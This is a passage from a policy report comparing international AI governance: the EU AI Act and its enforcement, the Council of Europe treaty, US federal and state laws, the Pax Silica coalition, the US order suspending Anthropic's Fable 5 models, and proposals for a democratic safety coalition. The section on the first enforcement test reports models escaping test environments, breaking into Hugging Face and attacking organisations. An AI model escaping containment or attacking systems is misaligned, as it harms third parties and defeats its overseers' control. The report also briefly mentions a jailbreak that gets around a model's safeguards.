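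The members finished their first joint guidance in time for a summer meeting in Seoul. It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and make results comparable, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is for outside evaluators and builds on an American document. The next round is due to cover AI agents, which cause some of the most serious current concerns.

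The United States has stayed in the network while rejecting global governance of AI. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The United States can still cooperate while pursuing those interests, because it gains if other countries adopt its testing methods. But members stay in the network partly because it does not decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release.

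### A treaty waiting for ratification

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and set up independent domestic oversight. A conference of the parties would review their reports but could not impose fines.

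The treaty has 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The Council of Europe says the signatories include all G7 members, though France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

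Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. Five ratifications are needed, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month that begins after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

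Even then, the treaty would leave out much of what worries governments about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, so ratification adds few new duties for companies there. The treaty's main value would be to commit countries that have no such law, but none of them has ratified it yet.

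### The AI Act as joint regulation

Under the AI Act, the EU's 27 states have identical rules for general-purpose models and have handed enforcement of them to a common authority, the European Commission's AI Office. This is the deepest level of joint regulation, and it means that a developer answers to one regulator instead of 27.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, because the Act treats these models as posing "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)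 lists the dangers these providers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta refused to sign, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act.

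The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Lawfare ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They are unusual among democracies, though China also requires security assessments.

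A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, about 11 days' sales. The fine alone might not deter a company that expected to gain more by skipping a test. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent, if the Commission is willing to use it.

The European Commission (2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. Private talks may fix problems quickly, but they leave outsiders, including other governments, unable to judge how well companies comply.

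The Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and it covers little of the research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Officials had argued that the technical standards were not ready. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The postponement does not affect the duties for frontier models, but European hospitals and employers will wait longer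 to learn how the rules work in practice.

### The first test of enforcement

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). A company can face a fine just for refusing such a request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

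On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The legal dispute is over whether the Act's exemption for research covers the two break-ins, which both happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The duty to assess a model's systemic risks would have little effect if a company could ignore everything it learned before release. But if lawmakers exempted testing, a regulator cannot remove the exemption because an incident was serious.

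The outcome also matters outside Europe because, if the lawyers are right, the strictest joint regulation in force does not cover an agent escaping from a laboratory, one of the accidents most likely to cross a border. The Commission would then have to wait until the model was on sale or ask the member states to change the law. Even if the Commission wins, it will have acted months after the break-ins, so its powers are more useful for encouraging companies to take care than for containing an escape.

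### Do Europe's rules spread through the market?

Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The AI Act already applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American developers.

Europe's rules on dangerous capabilities should spread further than its rules on how products look and behave. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If it tests its model for help with bioweapons to satisfy the AI Office, it has also tested the one used in America and India. But it can tell users in Paris that they are talking to a machine without telling users in Texas.

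It is hard to measure how much of this has happened. The leading laboratories were publishing safety frameworks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the Act is not the only reason for those frameworks. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta chose not to offer European users a model that could process images, and Apple delayed several AI features in Europe, though both companies blamed other EU laws.

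Foreign legislatures have copied less of the EU's AI Act than Brussels once hoped. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems and for models trained with very large amounts of compute, but its fines are much smaller than the EU's. Japan's 2025 law has no fines for developers, and Britain still has no general AI law. The EU's decision to postpone its own high-risk duties gives other governments another reason to wait. The EU has probably had more influence on the behaviour of a few American companies than on other countries' laws.

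### American rules

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework for testing frontier models by 1 August, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Under this framework, developers can give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concern that it might make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

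The National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks for these tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, through a process that began under the Biden administration. The order also lets developers and officials choose trusted partners to receive a model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

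A 30-day review is short compared with an American lead of four to nine months, and it need not delay a release if it runs alongside the company's own tests. The larger weakness is that the review is voluntary, so a company in a hurry can decline, and a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

Companies made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before anyone has decided what they should check. The accord is voluntary and sets no fines.

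US state laws are stricter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law and in 2028 will become the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

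These laws may not last. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). New York has opened registration for developers regardless.

### Where mutual recognition could begin

The European and American rules apply to many of the same companies and cover some of the same dangers. The European column below combines the AI Act with its code of practice.

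| | European Union | US states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required, and public, in California and New York | No duty |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No duty |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators in many cases | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Auditors promised by the end of 2026 |
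| Official tests | The Commission can demand access | None | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation in New York | None |

Safety frameworks overlap the most. The European code and California's law both require developers to plan for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European code adds harmful manipulation. A developer could write one framework for both, with an extra chapter on manipulation for the European regulator, and each regulator could accept the common part. Because the common part would cover the same harms, governments would avoid promising "safety" while meaning different things.

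Regulators could accept the same form for incident reports, and a company could meet every deadline by following the shortest one. Definitions of an incident are harder to reconcile. California's depends largely on death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a company whose AI agent broke into another firm's computers without hurting anyone might have to report it in Europe but not in California. Regulators could still agree to share the reports they receive with each other, which would be more useful for safety than reducing companies' paperwork.

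Recognition of test results is further off. The AI Office and CAISI both belong to the network of institutes, whose guidance gives them a common method. CAISI has also tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AISI, which shows that officials in different countries can work together. But the AI Office cannot rely on a result from a classified benchmark it is not allowed to see. It would be easier to start with unclassified tests for biological risks, which both sides already consider dangerous, and have each institute repeat a sample of the other's work.

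A formal treaty on recognition would also need an American partner with the right powers. When the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, the US Food and Drug Administration could already order companies to let its inspectors in. CAISI has no such power over AI developers. California does have powers, but the US Constitution restricts agreements between states and foreign governments. The Commission could act alone by accepting a framework written for California as partial evidence of compliance in Europe. The arrangement would last only as long as California's law, and the draft bill in Congress could end it.

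## Does the US-led technology coalition regulate AI?

Pax Silica, the main US-led AI coalition, sets no safety rules for AI companies. Its members promise to help each other obtain chips, minerals, energy and data centres, and a wider group of governments has signed a statement supporting regulation that promotes growth. In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two frontier models because it feared misuse, but it acted alone, and its coalition partners lost access along with everyone else.

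### From seven signatories to 25

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, seven countries signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed early in 2026, and the initiative had nine signatories by the time Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, spoke at the Hudson Institute.

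India signed the coalition's declaration in New Delhi in February. New India Abroad quotes an American official as saying the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist "the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations". The European Union, whose AI Act applies to American developers, signed the same declaration four months later.

The EU joined on 25 June, at a second summit in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine new parties that day, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. ITIF put the total at 25 by August. In the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), officials argued that signing would make chip supplies more secure and contribute to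 Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just proposed a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own supply, so the EU was joining an American supply network while trying to depend less on foreign ones.

The coalition's membership reflects the supply chain more than political values. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concludes that Washington favours partners that control bottlenecks, key companies or critical capabilities. Qatar, a monarchy with gas and capital, is a member. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* points out that Canada, a democratic ally with its own AI safety institute, attended the first summit but had still not joined after the second.

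### What the declaration commits members to

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the original declaration in full. Its members mostly "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "seek", and they set no deadlines, budgets or penalties. The most valuable promise for a smaller country is that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to frontier models. Members also agree that "trustworthy systems are essential", but they do not define trustworthiness or ask anyone to test for it.

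The Lithuanian government has published a milder version, also called the *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| December 2025 text | Lithuania's text |
|---|---|
| Recalls President Trump's call for American leadership | Does not mention Trump |
| "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| "coordinating the enforcement" of members' policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of those policies |
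| "only trusted information networks", free from control by "countries or entities of concern" | "trusted information networks" |

It is unclear which governments signed which wording. Countries that trade heavily with China would find the milder text easier to accept because it drops the passage that came closest to ruling out Chinese equipment.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. They support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim for "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They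 will explore exporting their AI technology together.

The statement's wording is weaker than MLex's summary of it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories do not agree to repeal any law, avoid licensing or limit a regulator's powers, and a government could argue that clear safety tests promote investment. Pax Silica has also not stopped the EU from regulating AI. Less than six weeks after the EU signed the coalition's founding declaration, the European Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers under the AI Act.

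Like the New Delhi declaration in February, the statement never uses the word "safety". It does not use "risk" either. The closest terms are "secure" and "trusted", which the signatories do not define. At the summit, Helberg said that his government viewed danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. That view covers an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but not engineered viruses or loss of human control.

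The statement does not require developers in signatory countries to run tests or report incidents. It is more likely to matter in domestic politics, where a company that opposes a safety bill can remind its government that it signed.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's announcement, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reproduces in part, lists the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives the same list. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counts only nine.

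The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing methods that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital systems that coordinate trade. The governments also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

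Under Zhao's distinction between the two meanings of *anquan*, this agreement is about security. The signatories worry that an outsider will steal, disrupt or take control of their technology. They do not address harm that a model might do while its lawful owner is running it, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models during testing.

The common definitions could still lead to joint export controls. If all ten governments put the same items on their export control lists and refused the same buyers, a company could no longer avoid American controls by selling from Japan or Singapore. But each government would have to change its own law or licensing policy first. The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica but did not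 sign, so the coalition's newest definitions lack the support of the government that licenses exports of ASML's machines.

Funding has been slow to arrive. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved, or officials had spent, of a $250 million Pax Silica fund announced in March. In August the State Department invited bids for a system in Panama that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to identify suspicious cargo and speed approved goods through customs. The department offered up to $50 million per award, but the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bean describes the request as $50 billion, evidently a mistake.

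The Panama project may be more useful to regulators than any of the declarations. Bean notes that tracking goods in real time could help governments enforce export controls on chips. A regulator that knew where large numbers of chips had gone would also know which data centres could train a frontier model, though Pax Silica's members have not agreed to use the data that way.

### A warning about joining both sides

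In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026), the undated draft would have told them that they could not belong to both the American coalition and WAICO, China's organisation. A country that joined WAICO could lose its present or future place in Pax Silica.

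The State Department had not sent the letter by 16 August, according to *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026). *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described it as unsent the next day. It is unclear whether any government has received it since.

Kazakhstan had already done what the draft warned against. The National lists it among Pax Silica's members, and El-Taher names it among the countries that Beijing attracted to WAICO. Losing a place in a non-binding group would matter little to such a country, but losing access to American chips would matter much more. A government that received the letter would probably ask whether Washington might withdraw that access next.

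The draft would let a member stay in Pax Silica without ever testing a model, but might require it to leave if it joined another organisation. That requirement concerns loyalty and would not make frontier models safer.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Thirteen days before the June summit, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The letter reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

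Anthropic had deployed Fable 5, the public model, to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and that only a limited group could use it. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Officials said they were worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had reportedly passed on a warning from an Amazon researcher. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

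It is hard to tell who was right. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic had received only spoken evidence when it had to comply. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is difficult to explain if the concern was purely technical. The Pentagon was still in its dispute with Anthropic over military use, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before Fable 5 returned, so the government's complaint probably had some basis.

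Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This letter cited two provisions as its legal basis, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first is a regulation on military intelligence uses in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the letter applied to people from every foreign country. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

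The main legal question is whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's parameters. BIS has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, so the House passed a bill in January on remote access to American technology.

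Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal authority plausible and suggested that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review, which had the text of the letter, was more sceptical because Commerce had restricted the models themselves and had not identified any dangerous answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the legal question may remain open until the government issues another order.

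On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of major American companies and government agencies, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic promised to find and reduce security risks, tell the government about any malicious activity it saw, and contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

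The order has given developers a strong reason to submit their next models for voluntary testing in the United States. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the testing route in Trump's June executive order. The United States has therefore acquired something close to a licensing power, without a published standard for using it.

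### Relying on one member's technology

The order made no exception for allies. Britain was a founding member of Pax Silica, and its AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model the same evening as everyone else. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities. After the order, those institutions knew that Washington could interrupt such work overnight.

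The centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders were among the European politicians who called for Europe to have its own AI, according to Shamir (2026) in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had asked Washington to lift the restrictions, though the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the reaction of allied governments as mixed.

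Both models were still under restrictions when Pax Silica's members met on 25 June. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The State Department runs Pax Silica, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need the department's formal approval. So the officials who promise partners access to American technology cannot guarantee it.

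The shutdown did limited practical damage. It lasted less than three weeks, users could switch to another model, and Americans suffered from it too. A longer shutdown would be far more serious for a hospital or ministry that had built its software around a single model. Greenberg Traurig warned that some business tools adopt the newest model automatically, so a customer may not know that it depends on that model.

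A foreign government cannot solve this problem by buying from two American companies, because the same official can write to both. It could keep an open-weight model in reserve on its own computers, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, and Pax Silica's members are trying not to depend on Chinese technology.

Joint rules could reduce the risk without removing Washington's power to act. Members might agree, for example, that a government which restricts a model must show its evidence to the others within a few days and exempt their safety institutes. If that government needed permission first, 25 governments could take weeks to approve a response to a real emergency. Explaining afterwards would cause little delay and would let allies judge whether the danger was real.

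### Do supply chains come first?

Pax Silica has taken only the first step towards joint regulation, agreeing on shared principles, and these mostly concern who supplies AI and barely address what AI is allowed to do. The San Francisco working groups could lead to common security standards, but the coalition's members have not agreed to recognise each other's tests, pass identical laws or create a common authority.

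Defenders of Pax Silica think governments have to secure the supplies AI depends on before they can regulate it freely. Bean argues that AI depends on physical things such as chips, cables, minerals, electricity and water, and that no country, not even the United States, controls all of them. If China can withhold a mineral that Japan or Germany needs, it can also press that country to abandon a policy Beijing dislikes, which might be a safety rule. The argument gained some force when the war with Iran halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks.

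Defenders also value the coalition's loose form because it lets each partner contribute what it does best through separate agreements with Washington, and lets governments that would never sign a treaty together take part. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) emphasizes that Israel and Qatar, which have no formal diplomatic relations, joined the same framework. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* adds that the initiative aims to build an economic order, not just to tell partners to avoid China.

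The argument about dependence is sound, but it also applies to dependence on the United States. A country that replaced every Chinese component with an American one would still have lost Fable 5 in June. Governments can also reduce dependence and regulate AI at the same time, as the EU did when it signed the declaration while preparing to enforce the AI Act. More chips and electricity also let companies build powerful models sooner, which makes safety rules more urgent.

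*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that shutting China out will raise costs and slow development everywhere. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a second source of minerals usually does cost more than the cheapest one. Partners will pay the extra cost only if they get something for it. Bean conceded that the coalition had produced few tangible results by the summer, but hoped for firm investments and mineral contracts by its first anniversary on 12 December 2026. In early December, Bureaucracy Times was still asking how Washington would pay for what it had announced.

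## Could a coalition of democracies enforce common safety rules?

A coalition of democracies could probably enforce safety rules on its smaller members, which need chips, models and customers from the others. It would have far more trouble with the United States, which supplies much of what the coalition could threaten to withhold. Several researchers have designed coalitions that, unlike Pax Silica, would give members real duties, but none of these designs includes a convincing penalty for the strongest member.

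### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out his version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026).

Amodei wants governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Independent testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could then stop or reverse the model's release. Democracies would coordinate these rules, share chips and chip-making machines among themselves, and deny them to adversaries. Coalition members would also defend each other with AI and refuse to use it for repression. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join once they met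 the coalition's standards.

The argument depends on five premises:

1. AI will soon be a dominant source of national power.
2. Democracies control the supplies needed to build it.
3. They can agree on safety tests.
4. Shared benefits will attract more members.
5. Denying chips to rivals will hold them back.

Only the premise about tests concerns safety directly. The others explain why a country would join and what it would lose by leaving.

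### Power and the danger of a race

Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to making drones, and so on. He thinks a country whose AI was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. That three-year gap is at least four times the American lead over China, which is four to nine months.

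The physicist Max Tegmark accepts that AI may become this powerful but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked an earlier version of Amodei's plan, the "entente", in which democracies would gain an advantage partly by "scaling quickly". Tegmark argued that China would respond by racing too, that both sides would neglect safety, and that one of them would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knew how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because both sides would lose as soon as either finished.

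The best reply to Tegmark's objection is that a coalition with a secure lead has time to slow down and test. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a closer race would put more pressure on democracies to cut corners. But a coalition formed to outcompete China could increase enmity, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity makes the leader less careful. Amodei's 2026 essay drops the phrase "scaling quickly" and adds a government power to stop a dangerous model. That power answers Tegmark only if governments would use it with a rival close behind.

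One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. People who mainly fear dictatorship may accept some risk of an accident to stay ahead, while those who mainly fear losing control gain little from a democracy winning the race.

Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", which people can control, but would have to prove AGI safe before selling it. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing in an hour. Nobody can calculate such a figure for AGI, so his standard would halt AGI for now, as he intends. He then expects the United States and China to press weaker countries to follow. His plan also ends with powerful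 states imposing rules on others, but China would be one of them. It works only if the American and Chinese governments both fear accidents enough to act without a promise from the other.

### Who controls the supplies

The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Many steps in that chain have only one to three suppliers. By contrast, each item on the main international list of nuclear dual-use goods has six to 59 manufacturers, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He concludes that an agreement on chips would need the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

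Such a small group would be easy to assemble, but a single member could undermine it. If the Dutch government let ASML keep selling machines to a country under penalty, the other members could not make the penalty work. Taiwan, whose factories matter most, could hardly sign an ordinary treaty because only about a dozen states recognize it diplomatically. Democracies also depend on China, which dominates the processing of critical minerals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend joint investment to reduce it.

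### Agreeing on the tests

Lawmakers already agree on some measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills in American states with international approaches up to June 2026 and identifies four recurring measures for frontier developers. But the modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while the strictest made little progress.

The power to stop a release is more controversial. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let an outside evaluator block a model. It adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including definitions of dangerous thresholds, does not exist yet. The 27 EU countries have already accepted such a power, since the European Commission can restrict a model. Democracies could therefore agree quickly on company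 reports and test methods, but would need much longer to agree on which test results should keep a model off the market.

### What members would gain

A member of Amodei's coalition could buy chips freely and benefit from common approval of AI-designed medicines. Faster construction may be just as valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, adding up its costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years. They estimated that it would be worth about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows how much of that value each change would remove.

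| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

A government can offer developers a large reward without a subsidy by approving their data centres faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest conditions for faster approval, such as clean energy and investment in the grid, and a government could add compliance with safety tests. A typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany, so Germany has more time to save.

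The model also shows how easily leakage could occur. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates is worth about 3.5% more than an American one, leaving aside the war with Iran. If safety rules delayed only the American one by a year, the Emirati advantage would grow to nearly 10%. These figures are tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. The Emirates need American chips to attract these data centres, so the coalition could make chip sales conditional on the same safety rules.

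A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) recommended something similar, with tiers of access to chips and deals with countries that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that overly strict controls would shut American companies out of foreign markets and probably slow AI development.

Rewards are hard to design because the coalition often cannot take back the ones a country values most. O'Keefe warns that a member could leave with the chips and model weights it had received. The coalition could instead offer access to models in its own data centres, but every government has known since June 2026 that Washington can cut off such access overnight.

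### Denying chips to rivals

Chip export controls have delayed China's AI development without stopping it, and they do not by themselves make Chinese AI safer. A penalty changes a government's behaviour only if the government can end it by complying. Amodei would deny chips to adversaries and admit to the coalition only countries that reject AI-powered repression. Beijing would see that condition as a demand to change how it governs. It would not get chips by adopting the coalition's safety tests, so denying it chips gives it no reason to adopt them.

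Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on safety alone. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large numbers of them if inspectors confirmed that it regulated frontier training. A country that lost access could regain it by correcting the violation. He argues that this would be less hostile to China than the present controls, which offer no way to earn access. O'Keefe would admit most states that accept the terms, but he concedes that his plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

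### Dangers that cross the coalition's borders

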